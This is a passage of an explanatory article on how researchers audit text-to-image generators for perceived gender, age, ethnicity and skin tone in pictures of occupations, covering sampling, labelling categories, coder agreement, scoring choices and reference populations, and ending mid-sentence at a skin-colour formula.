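# Measuring age, ethnicity and gender in AI-generated images of occupations: methods and pitfalls

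## How an audit of occupational images works

Text-to-image generators, such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL·E and the image tools in Google's Gemini, produce a picture from a written prompt. An occupational prompt, such as "a photo of a surgeon", names a person's job and specifies nothing else about them. The picture will still show someone who looks male or female to most viewers, who seems to be about a certain age, and whom viewers would probably place in some ethnic category.

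Researchers audit image generators by running occupational prompts many times, labelling the people who appear, and comparing the counts with a standard such as the makeup of the real workforce. The labels record perceived attributes, or how a figure looks to a viewer, because a generated surgeon has no birth date or identity to check. The images can change people's beliefs about how groups are distributed in the real world, according to user studies cited in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026).

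### Why one prompt gives many pictures

Most current generators work in roughly the way Smith and colleagues describe. A text encoder converts the prompt into a long list of numbers. The generator then creates a small, compressed image of random noise, and a neural network trained on huge numbers of captioned images turns the noise into a picture step by step, guided by the encoded prompt. A decoder expands the result to full size. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so the same prompt for a surgeon can show a different person each time. A number called the seed fixes the noise, and the same seed with the same model and settings normally produces the same picture. *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) describes another family of generators, which build an image as a sequence of codes, much as a language model builds a sentence, and choose each code partly by chance.

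Each prompt corresponds to a probability distribution over possible pictures, and an audit estimates some feature of it, such as the chance that the surgeon looks like a woman. An auditor learns almost nothing about that chance from one picture. The draws should also be independent, which takes some care with chat-style products. Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, collected images of medical staff from four generators in July and August 2025, and refreshed the browser page before every request so that earlier pictures could not influence later ones.

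### Six choices, followed through one invented audit

In a made-up example, an auditor asks an image generator for "a photo of a surgeon" 100 times. A coder, meaning a person or program that labels images, classifies 24 of the surgeons as women and 76 as men. 45 look younger than 40, 50 look between 40 and 60, and 5 look older. The coder labels 70 as White, 14 as Asian, 6 as Black and 5 as Hispanic, and cannot decide about the other 5. The auditor subtracts 24 from 50 and reports that the share of women is 26 percentage points below 50%.

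That headline reflects six choices that could have been made differently: the prompt, the number of images, the label categories, the coder, the score, and the reference population, which is the real or ideal distribution used as the standard.

If the auditor had described the work ("a person who operates on patients") instead of naming the job, the count might have been 35 women. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found a gap of that order in Midjourney, where men made up 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the role. It covered 67 occupations with only one picture per occupation and wording, so the gap amounts to eleven pictures. The number of people requested can matter too. When Beldagli and colleagues asked for ten people in one picture instead of one, the share of women across their ten medical roles rose from about 44% to 50% in Midjourney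 and from about 30% to 36% in Gemini. Language is another variable, and Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, built a set of 21,140 images from multilingual prompts partly to study it. Some auditors now spread their images over several wordings. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used five templates for every occupation and model and generated 20 images from each.

The fewer images an audit uses, the more its result depends on chance. If the generator's true rate is 24% women, an auditor who stops at nine pictures has about one chance in twelve of seeing no women, and about one in seven of seeing four or more. Even with 100 pictures, a count of 24 women is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 33%. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tabulates earlier work that ranges from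 6 images per prompt to 10,000. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used 200 images per model and found that most earlier studies used no more than 20.

The choice of label categories can hide or reveal differences between groups. A form that offered only "White" and "non-White" would have counted 25 or 30 non-White surgeons in the invented sample, depending on where the undecided five went, and hidden that only 6 looked Black. The way undecided cases are counted can also change the results substantially. Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Medicine*, requested 100 images of each of 19 kinds of American medical specialist from DALL·E 2, a 2022 model, and had four medical residents label them by unanimous consensus. The residents labeled 40.5% of the general surgery images "other or unknown"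 for race and 22.9% White. Excluding the "other or unknown" images raises the White share to almost 39%.

A second coder would probably have counted gender the same way, but agreement on age is much less likely. A colleague might well have put 55, not 45, of the invented surgeons under 40. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, two raters disagreed about gender in one of 1,200 images and about age in 226, which gave a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of only 0.605 for age. Software is faster but makes its own errors. The model that labelled images for Mucher and colleagues tended to label people Hispanic when human reviewers labelled them White.

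The score turns counts into a number that can be compared across jobs or generators, and different scores can rank the same generators differently. Cho and colleagues report two for gender. One is an average in which every man counts −1 and every woman +1, so the invented surgeons get −0.52. The other is the mean absolute deviation,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|p_i-\bar{p}\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of categories, $p_i$ is the share of images in category $i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the equal share (0.5 for two genders). For the surgeons it comes to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is an even split and 0.5 means that everyone has the same gender. Now add 100 pictures of nurses, 76 of them women. The average over both jobs is zero, which looks like perfect balance, while the deviation, worked out for each job separately, stays at 0.26. Something close to this happened in the real data. The generators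 Karlo and minDALL-E had nearly the same average, −0.22 and −0.25, but Karlo's deviation was 0.35 against minDALL-E's 0.20. All of Karlo's engineers were men and all of its library assistants were women, and in the average such jobs cancel out.

The final decision is which reference population to use. The invented auditor used parity, an equal share for each gender. If 22% of the country's practising surgeons and 38% of its trainees are women, the same 24 pictures of women support three conclusions: women fall far short of half, they appear about as often as they do in the profession, or they appear less often than they do among trainees. Sutera and colleagues found the same problem with real data. Their pictures had significantly too few women in 6 of the 19 specialties (and too many in 7) when compared with practising physicians, but too few in 12 when compared with current residents. Mucher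 and colleagues decline to say what an unbiased generator would show, which they call a normative question.

### Open prompts and specified prompts

An auditor can also specify the demographics in the prompt, as in "a photo of a Black female surgeon", and check whether the picture matches. With an open prompt, the auditor checks who appears by default, and everything that follows is about this kind of test. The two results can easily differ, since a generator might draw a convincing female surgeon whenever a user requests one and still show men 95% of the time when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

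Large datasets often contain both open prompts and prompts that specify demographics, and mixing them up would invalidate an analysis. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) crossed 14 demographic terms, two sexes and eight occupations in 27 generators, which gave 30,240 images of specified people. It then left terms out to see the defaults, which brought the total to 51,300. Half of the occupational portraits released with *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* show women because the prompts requested one woman and one man for each job. Counting genders in that release would therefore wrongly suggest that Midjourney shows women and men equally often by default. The male-heavy figures above come from an earlier batch with open prompts, which is not in the release.

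A commercial image generator may alter a prompt that leaves race and gender unspecified. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, like "firefighter". A spokesperson told New Scientist that the company was modifying the prompts given to DALL·E 2. An auditor who types an occupational prompt into a commercial product therefore measures the model together with any processing the company applies to the prompt first. Running a downloaded model locally at least lets the auditor know which prompt it received.

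Google paused Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024 after problems with such defaults. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, conceded that some of the images were inaccurate or even offensive. The explanation, quoted by Fox Business in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, distinguished open prompts, which should return a range of people, from prompts for a specific type of person.

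### The early audits, 2022–2023

In 2015, Matthew Kay and colleagues compared the share of women in image search results for occupations with US labour statistics. A 2021 follow-up by Danaë Metaxa and colleagues added race. Researchers applied the same method to image generators when these became widely available in 2022. The models they tested have long since been replaced, so these audits are now of interest mainly for their methods.

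Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of ten occupations, with the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the job. They classified the faces with CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers. For each gender and racial group, they averaged these numbers over photographs of people who had stated their gender and race, then gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. By this measure, 99% of the software developers were White, against 56% in the US workforce, and every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant was female. The researchers called this amplification because the images exaggerated an existing imbalance. The method assigned every face to one of three racial groups (White, Black or Asian), so its results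 are only loosely comparable with workforce statistics. The researchers also tested DALL·E, which returned a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features for occupational prompts, apparently because OpenAI had intervened.

Cho and colleagues covered more jobs (83) but generated only nine images per prompt. They measured skin tone on a ten-step scale instead of race, because they considered it unreliable to infer racial identity from appearance, and used a uniform distribution as their standard. Their audit, *DALL-Eval*, did not include OpenAI's DALL·E models, despite its name. In all three generators they tested for bias, skin tones clustered around steps 5 and 6 regardless of the job.

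*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) is an early example of an audit of several attributes at once. It measured age as well as gender and race, unlike the two audits above. Naik and Nushi ran open prompts for more than 40 occupations through DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1 and kept the first 50 images per prompt that contained people. Three crowd workers labelled every image, choosing from two genders, seven racial groups and four age bands (child or minor, 18–40, 40–60, over 60). Naik and Nushi accepted a label if at least two workers agreed and discarded the image if all three differed. They compared the gender and race results with US labour statistics for 2022.

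| Finding for open occupational prompts | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women within 5 points of the US workforce | 8 of 43 occupations | 7 of 43 occupations |
| Occupations with no Black person in any image | 72% | 37% |
| Jobs shown almost entirely as aged 18–40 | administrative assistant, customer service representative, receptionist, electrician, nurse (at least 96%) | bartender, computer programmer, telemarketer, electrician (at least 98%) |
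| Jobs shown mostly as aged 40–60 | truck driver, chief executive (at least 78%) | chief executive, custodian, clergy member (at least 60%) |
| Jobs where people over 60 were prominent | clergy member, tax collector | bus driver |

Both generators ranked occupations in roughly the right order, from mostly male to mostly female, but few occupations came close to the workforce figure for women. Across occupations, the share of women in the pictures correlated with the real share at 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. The ranking by White share was much less accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.20. White people made up at least 70% of the pictures for the bare prompt "person" in both models, but among childcare workers and housekeepers they fell short of their workforce share by more than 50%.

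The zeros may be due to chance, because a generator that shows a Black person in 2% of its pictures for a job would still produce none in more than a third of batches of 50. The age findings come without workforce figures, so they describe the pictures but don't show how far the pictures differ from the real workforce.

The design also has some minor problems. Naik and Nushi used "a portrait of a" for DALL·E 2 and "a photo of a" for Stable Diffusion, because each wording produced better faces in that model, so differences between the two models' results could come from the wording. The paper gives the number of occupations as 44 in one place and 43 in another, and its appendix lists 42. The age results include truck drivers and tax collectors, even though the paper gives both as examples of unusable prompts. These problems would not overturn a finding as lopsided as 96% of nurses looking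 under 40. But the paper reports the occupational results one attribute at a time, so readers cannot tell whether the women in the pictures looked younger than the men.

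## Gender and the problem of labelling an invented person

Perceived gender is the gender that viewers assign to a depicted person from appearance alone. It is easy to confuse with sex, which concerns the body; with gender identity, a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither; and with gender expression, the way someone presents through hair, clothes, make-up and manner. These can differ in a living person. For example, strangers may mistake a woman in a hard hat and overalls for a man, which changes neither her sex nor her gender identity. A generated figure has no body or sense of self, so it has only the gender expression that the generator drew and the gender that viewers perceive.

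Audits often use looser terms. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 47,040 prompts, calls the attribute "sex", although its software infers it from pictures. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial image-analysis services. Of the eight that classified gender, seven returned "male" or "female". The other, Clarifai, called the attribute "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine", which is closer to what a picture can show.

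### Codes and cues

The usual codes are man and woman, often with a third for "other", "unclear" or "undetermined". The third code covers many different kinds of image. Girrbach and colleagues dropped 302,829 images, about 9% of those they generated, because their software detected people in them but could not recognise anyone's gender. A sample of these showed figures in shadow, blurred or distant people, isolated body parts, infants and non-human creatures. *BiasIG* has no third code. When its software returns "unknown", the program repeats the query and discards the image if the result is still "unknown".

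It is harder to say which cues produce the labels. For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues read the documentation of 92 image databases used in face analysis. The vast majority cited no source for their race and gender categories, and the vast majority did not document how annotators applied them. An experiment described in *How Computers See Gender* found that eyes, cheeks and lips contributed most to predicting a gender label, so software may partly be responding to make-up. Hair and clothing also affect the label, though not reliably. Microsoft's service returned "woman" for a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick, but "boy" for a blonde trans woman in fuchsia lipstick.

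An auditor who wants to compare how men and women are posed or dressed needs gender labels that don't rely on pose or clothing. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes earlier work on DALL·E 2 in which women in female-dominated occupations smiled more, and tilted their heads down more, than men did. If a coder settles doubtful faces by treating a smile as a sign of a woman, the audit will find that women smile more partly because the coder labelled smiling figures as women. Clothing such as aprons and hard hats creates the same problem. Girrbach and colleagues showed their software only a crop around each person to keep the background from influencing the label, but a crop still includes the person's clothing.

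### The argument that no label is true

There is a more basic objection, which would apply even if every coder agreed:

1. Whether someone belongs to a gender category depends at least partly on how that person identifies.
2. An invented person does not identify as anything.
3. So no gender label is true of an invented person, and an audit that counts "women" is counting something that isn't there.

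*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) treats gender as a matter of self-identification and self-determination, which is a stronger view than the opening premise requires. There is also evidence that appearance doesn't determine real people's gender. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker collected 2,450 Instagram portraits, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had applied to their own pictures, and ran them through four of the commercial services. On average, the services matched the hashtag for 98.3% of pictures tagged "woman" and 97.6% of those tagged "man", but for only 87.3% of those tagged "transwoman" and 70.5% of those tagged "transman". If appearance determined gender, the services would have been right about the other 29.5% of trans men, which hardly anyone who accepts the premise would claim.

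When a prompt doesn't specify gender, it is hard to deny that the invented person in the image has none. A novelist can make a character a woman by saying that she is one, and a user who requests "a female surgeon" arguably does the same, but "a photo of a surgeon" leaves the gender unspecified. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) notes that its "fictive humans" have no inherent gender or ethnicity. Labelling sex instead of gender would not solve the problem, because the figure has no chromosomes either.

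An auditor can accept this whole argument and still continue the audit, which counts how many pictures viewers would see as showing a woman. Viewers do form such impressions, and they usually agree. If the concern is that people learn from pictures who does which job, those impressions are what the audit should measure. Girrbach and colleagues even argue that the absence of a real person counts in favour of labelling. They say that good practice with photographs of real people is to let them state their own gender, but that a generated image shows no real person who could be misidentified.

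Suppose a generated image shows a surgeon in cap, mask and gown, with only the eyes visible. Many viewers would probably still say the figure is a man, some of them because it is a surgeon. A study of what audiences take away from pictures should count that impression, but an audit of the generator that counts it partly measures the coders' own beliefs about surgeons. The coding rules therefore have to specify whether a label records what is visible or what viewers assume. If it records what is visible, the masked surgeon is labelled "undetermined".

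Suppose coders label 100 pictured surgeons as 49 men and 21 women, with 30 masked figures left undetermined. Leaving out the masked figures puts women at 30%, but the share could be from 21% to 51%, depending on how coders would label the masked figures without their masks. Surgeons are also masked far more often than chief executives, so leaving out undetermined pictures affects some jobs more than others.

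A figure seen from behind, with a long plait and a fitted jacket, can still be labelled for perceived gender. Most viewers would say "a woman" without seeing a face, and perceived gender requires only that viewers agree. The label is not a guess about the front of the figure, which the generator never drew.

Androgynous faces are difficult to label. If five viewers out of ten say "man" and five say "woman", viewers don't agree on a gender, but a majority vote among three coders will still produce a label that looks certain and depends on who happened to be coding. Recording the split preserves the disagreement, and an "undetermined" option distinguishes viewers who can't tell from those who are sure but disagree. Perceived gender depends on who is viewing, and the split may change with their country or age, so an audit that relies on it should describe its coders.

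### Non-binary people

If coders can choose only "man" or "woman", the count of non-binary people will be zero whatever the images show. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker found the same limit in services that classify the gender of real people. For portraits tagged "agender", "genderqueer" and "nonbinary", they set the accuracy at 0% by reasoning alone, since the services could not return a correct answer. An auditor who uses a man/woman form therefore cannot conclude from it that a generator "never depicts non-binary people".

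The obvious alternative to using two gender labels is to add a third. Girrbach and colleagues repeated their labelling with "nonbinary" as an extra option, and the software assigned it to 332 of 5,675,715 detected people, or about 6 in every 100,000. It is unclear from this count whether the generators hardly ever draw people who look non-binary or the software hardly ever assigns that label. Removing fixed labels doesn't help much either. When Luccioni and colleagues used captioning software to produce free-text descriptions of occupational pictures, 98% of the captions contained a gendered term and none contained "non-binary". Luo and colleagues keep two codes because, they argue, software cannot reliably infer non-binary gender from visual features.

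The same reasoning applies to human coders. "Non-binary" names an identity, and people who hold it look all sorts of ways, so a coder who has to spot it must rely on a stereotype. 404 Media reported on the Cass Review, a 2024 review of gender services for young people in England, and described an apparently AI-generated illustration in it as a "non-binary child" with a light pink quiff. The label seems to have been based on the hair, since the article also noted that generators tend to show queer people as white, with short pink or purple hair.

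Prompts that name a gender identity show what generators associate with it. Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, put gender identity terms into ten templates and tested DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, all now obsolete. Annotators found text or symbols in 28% of the pictures for non-binary terms, significantly more than for words such as "man" and "woman", and flags in 18% of those for "queer". In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), an interview study of Stable Diffusion users, one participant described the faces generated for "Person of Nonbinary Gender" as "women-lite". The researchers then checked this using cosine similarity, which measures how alike two pictures are after software has turned them into lists of numbers. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The non-binary pictures scored 0.64 to 0.78 against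 pictures of a "Woman" and 0.38 to 0.46 against those of a "Man".

A coder who labels a figure "non-binary" because it has lilac hair would therefore count more stereotyped images as better representation. The same coder would miss a non-binary accountant who looks like any other accountant, which is roughly what participants in the interview study hoped to see. It is more honest to code appearance as "androgynous" or "undetermined" and to state that the audit does not measure the representation of non-binary people. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker suggest replacing gender with visible features such as beards, make-up and dresses. They also warn that software trained to recognise trans people could be used against them, which is a reason not to build a better detector just to report a non-binary count.

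### *Stable Bias*: comparing pictures without labelling them

Luccioni and colleagues responded to the objection about invented people by designing an audit in which nobody labels a picture. It compares generated pictures of occupations with others whose prompts contain identity words.

1. They filled the template "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work" with 17 options for ethnicity and 4 for gender ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and plain "person"), which gave 68 prompts.
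2. They generated 2,040 pictures from these prompts with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, or ten per prompt and model.
3. A model called BLIP, which answers questions about images, turned each picture into a list of numbers. Taking the numbers from its question-answering part kept the focus on the person depicted.
4. A clustering algorithm sorted the 2,040 lists into 24 groups of similar pictures, without using the prompts.
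5. They generated pictures for 146 occupations, converted them in the same way, and recorded which of the 24 clusters each one fell into.

The prompts behind a cluster indicate what it contains. The largest cluster, with 40.1% of all occupational images, came mostly from prompts that combined "White" or "Caucasian" with "man" or no gender word. Four clusters in which "woman" was prominent together held 25.5%. To compare this with the US workforce, Luccioni and colleagues sorted the occupations into fifths by their actual share of women and added up the shares of the clusters that had "woman" among their two most common gender phrases.

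| Occupations, by share of women in the US workforce | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce figures at both ends of the range and fell short in the middle, while DALL·E 2 fell far short almost everywhere. Both models date from 2022, but the method works on any generator, and the researchers ran it on 11 more systems.

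The method's main advantage is that it can detect combinations of gender and ethnicity. The prompts vary words for both together, so a cluster can form around, say, pictures of Black women. One cluster, whose most common phrases were "woman", "non-binary", "Black" and "African American", contained 2.7% of all occupational pictures. None of DALL·E 2's 210 pictures for "laboratory technician" were in that cluster, a finding that didn't require coders to decide any individual technician's gender or ethnicity.

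Still, the identity words largely serve as labels, applied to clusters instead of individual pictures. When the table compares the clusters featuring "woman" with the percentage of women in the workforce, it counts every picture in those clusters as a woman. This label is also rough, because the largest of those clusters mixes pictures from "woman" and "non-binary person" prompts. That fits the "women-lite" complaint, and it means the method can't count non-binary people either.

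It also assumes that the generator depicts identity words sensibly. If "non-binary person" yields flags and lilac hair, those features help define the cluster, and an ordinary-looking figure will land in a different one. A word may also have hardly any visible effect. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), which asked viewers to rate pictures from explicit prompts, shows men generated from "A man with deep wrinkles" who don't appear to have any. Researchers also have to choose the words and the number of clusters. Luccioni and colleagues started from US census categories and added synonyms, and they acknowledge that their gender terms leave out much of trans experience and of gender outside the United States. BLIP has biases of its own as well.

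A more recent method, *SCALEX* (2025), makes the comparison inside the generator, before there is a picture to label. It checks whether the model's internal representation of "a doctor" is closer to that of "male" or "female", and can also cluster many prompts without fixed categories. The method needs neither a coder nor image-reading software, but the auditor must have access to the model's internals. The result also still depends on what the model has learned to associate with the words "male" and "female".

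## Ethnicity categories and skin tone

Perceived ethnicity is the racial or ethnic category that viewers assign to a depicted person from appearance alone. It can differ from ancestry (where a person's forebears lived), nationality (a legal status) and self-identification (the group a person claims). A woman from Lima with four Korean grandparents may hold a Peruvian passport, call herself Latina and look East Asian to most strangers. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) uses a similar example, Asian immigrants in Latin America, to distinguish race, which it defines by physical traits, from ethnicity, which it defines by culture. A person in a generated image has no ancestry, nationality or self-identification, so only perceived ethnicity can be measured.

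*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) cites research showing that people use signs of education when they judge someone's race, and that their judgments also depend on their own racial identity. In images of occupations, viewers might therefore label the same ambiguous face differently depending on whether the person wears a surgeon's scrubs or a cleaner's overalls.

### One face under six lists

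FairFace is a collection of 108,501 photographs of real people, mostly from Flickr, for training and testing software that labels faces. It uses seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from a list they attribute to the US Census Bureau (White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, Latino). They added finer groups that they thought looked clearly distinct, and dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few examples. An audit that uses the seven groups therefore cannot record any surgeon as Native American. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) used the same groups, with FairFace as its reference, to evaluate GPT-4o's image generator. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, contains no evaluation of race or skin tone.

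In the census, by contrast, people classify themselves. In 2020 they could select several races and answered a separate question about Hispanic origin, so a Hispanic person could be of any race. The definition of White included people with origins in the Middle East and North Africa, but a 2024 revision of the federal standards gave them their own category.

Medical audits often cite the Chicago Face Database, a free set of face photographs with ratings for research, but they adapt its categories differently. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* used White, Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino, Indian (including Middle Eastern), multiracial and undetermined. *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* (Lee, Morcos and colleagues, 2024) cites the same database, among others, for its categories: White, Black,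 Asian, Latino and "unable to determine or other". Its Asian category includes both East and South Asians. A doctor who looks Indian therefore shares a category with Middle Eastern doctors in the first audit and with Chinese doctors in the second.

*BiasIG* has only four ethnicity categories: White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. Reviewers in the study by Beldagli and colleagues had the fewest options, Caucasian and non-Caucasian.

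Suppose ten viewers describe in their own words the ethnicity of a generated surgeon with olive skin, dark wavy hair and brown eyes. Four say Middle Eastern, three Latina, two Indian and one Italian. If each viewer then picked the nearest category on each list, the results would be as follows.

| List | Where the ten answers go | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Kärkkäinen and Joo; also OpenAI | Middle Eastern 4, Latino 3, Indian 2, White 1 | Middle Eastern |
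| Hospital-leadership audit | Indian (including Middle Eastern) 6, Hispanic/Latino 3, White 1 | Indian |
| Lee and colleagues | Undetermined or other 4, Latino 3, Asian 2, White 1 | Undetermined or other |
| US census list, 2020 definition of White | White 5, Latino 3, Asian 2 | White |
| Luo and colleagues (*BiasIG*) | South Asian 2, White 1, no matching category 7 | South Asian, if anyone keeps the image |
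| Beldagli and colleagues | Caucasian 1 or 5, depending on whether Middle Eastern people count as Caucasian | Non-Caucasian, or a tie |

The viewers' impressions are the same in every row. Even on the longest list, the label depends partly on which coders are chosen. If three coders were drawn at random from a large pool with these views, all three would choose different labels about 30% of the time. When this happened with their own photographs, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the image to three more workers and discarded it if those disagreed as well. This gives a cleaner dataset, but an audit that did the same would lose ambiguous figures more often than typical ones.

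The lists differ most over the Latino category. Kärkkäinen and Joo treat it as a race that viewers can judge from the face. Luo and colleagues exclude it because Latinos vary widely in racial appearance, so they think a coder could identify them only by relying on stereotypes. The evidence favours the second view, at least on reliability. Khan and Fu cite work in which observers perceived Hispanic and Indigenous Americans less consistently than Americans of African or European descent.

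But without a Latino category, coders give the people who would have been in it another label or discard them, and the auditor cannot notice that a generator almost never draws someone whom viewers would call Latino. Lee and colleagues labelled only 11 of 1,000 generated physicians Latino, while 7% of American physicians are. Part of that gap could come from the coders, since some people who call themselves Latino look White to strangers. It still seems better to keep the category as a record of impressions, and to be careful about comparing it with statistics based on self-identification.

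### What merging hides

In the hospital-leadership audit, reviewers chose from the seven labels above, one of which already combined Indian and Middle Eastern figures. For the analysis, the researchers merged every label except White into "non-White". The published results for October 2024 give only the White share: 94.5% for DALL·E 3, 75.0% for Midjourney and 51.5% for Google's Imagen 3.

The ethnicity categories were merged into White and non-White because some groups had very few images from a given generator. DALL·E 3 produced 378 White executives out of 400, which left 22 images for six other labels, an average of fewer than four each. Counts that small depend mostly on chance. Merging also removes some disagreement between coders, because if one labels an image "Indian" and another labels it "Hispanic", both labels count as "non-White".

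The argument is much weaker for Imagen 3, which produced 194 images outside the White category. The results don't show whether most of these executives looked Black, Asian or Latino. Any executive whose ethnicity the reviewers left undetermined would also count towards diversity, because the percentages are out of all 400 images. The researchers acknowledge that merging the categories may hide important differences in representation.

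Merging ethnic groups into a single non-White figure can mislead. In data from Lee and colleagues, 108 of 200 physicians generated by Jasper Art in February 2024 looked White, 57 looked Black, 29 looked Asian, none looked Latino, and 6 fell outside these groups. The merged non-White share is 46%, compared with 37% of American physicians, so an auditor with two categories would conclude that the generator was more diverse than the profession. With the full list, the same auditor would see nearly five times the real share of Black physicians, too few Asian physicians and no Latino ones. Even this list is too coarse to show whether the missing Asian physicians would have looked Chinese or Indian, which is why Luo and colleagues object to merging East and South Asians.

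An auditor can avoid most of this loss by coding with the long list, publishing every count, and merging categories only for the statistical test that needs larger cells. Readers can then regroup the counts to match another audit. The data from Beldagli and colleagues can't be regrouped this way because their reviewers did not divide "non-Caucasian" any further.

### Datasets with the same category names

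Annotators who use the same list of racial categories may still label faces differently. Khan and Fu compared four collections of face photographs, FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, all of which have categories for White, Black, Asian and Indian or South Asian people. They trained the same kind of image classifier on 80% of the faces in each collection, so that each classifier learned how that collection's annotators assigned race. They then tested every classifier on all four collections.

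| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on its own collection | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The BFW classifier did worst, matching FairFace's labels for only 64.1% of faces. BFW contains just 800 people, so many FairFace faces may have been unlike any the classifier had seen. To check whether the annotators' rules also differed, Khan and Fu split each collection into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Classifiers from the same collection had far less training data than the four original classifiers, but on average they agreed with one another more than the originals did. On FairFace's images, for example, the average kappa was 0.596 for classifiers from the same collection and 0.549 for classifiers from different collections.

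Khan and Fu conclude that the annotators' rules conflict, but the experiment supports this only in part. Three classifiers trained on parts of one collection share its gaps as well as its rules, so they may make the same mistakes about unfamiliar faces. LAOFIW was also an exception, because its classifiers agreed with each other less than the mixed group did on most of the other collections.

The classifiers' disagreements were systematic. In the two collections with several photographs of each person, the classifiers agreed almost completely about some people and repeatedly disagreed about others across their photographs. Agreement also varied by category, with an average kappa of 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White.

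Khan and Fu suspected that the figure for Black faces was high because the collections contained a narrow range of them, so it may not mean that this label is especially trustworthy. They gathered 27 to 49 photographs from each of eight ethnic groups, two for each broad category, and ran the four classifiers on them.

| Broad category | More consistent group (kappa) | Less consistent group (kappa) |
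|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
| White | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |
| Asian | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |
| South Asian | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |

The samples are small, and the researchers chose them by hand from pictures of public figures, festivals and travel, but the gaps are large and appear in every category. High agreement can therefore mean that the faces fit a stereotype. If a generator produces only one type of Black surgeon, coders will label the images easily, and the audit will report excellent reliability for images with hardly any variety. An audit that uses software should also name the collection the software was trained on, because two programs with identical category names may count the same images differently.

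### Scales for skin tone

Some auditors code skin tone, the lightness or colour of the depicted skin, instead of racial categories. Luo and colleagues call such measures superficial because people also distinguish racial groups by other features. Kärkkäinen and Joo found evidence for this when they plotted measured skin colour for each of their groups and could not use it to separate East Asian faces from White ones.

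Skin tone is probably a poor substitute for ethnicity, but it matters in its own right. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites research that links perceived skin tone to wages, education and health within minority groups in the United States. If a generator gave every Black surgeon light skin, counting images by ethnicity would not reveal it.

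The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin responds to ultraviolet light, has six types. Type I skin burns easily and never tans, and type VI never burns. The scale began with four types, and the two darkest were added later. Critics say that it still distinguishes light skin more finely than dark. Schumann and colleagues cite a study in which the standard definitions fitted only 42% of an ethnically diverse group. The scale is also poorly suited to generated people, who have no history of burning or tanning, so coders have to ignore the definitions and match each figure's skin to a colour.

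The Monk Skin Tone scale, by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten steps from light to dark, each shown as a colour sample. Monk designed it for judging appearance and chose tones to cover the range of people in the Americas. Felix von Luschan's much older chart has 36 steps, but Schumann and colleagues argue that so many shades would overload coders and reduce agreement. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation cites the Monk scale but reports only four bands (light, medium, dark and very dark), without stating which steps belong to each.

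### Measuring skin colour from pixels

Software can also calculate skin tone from the image. The usual measure is the individual typology angle, for which *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) gives the formula

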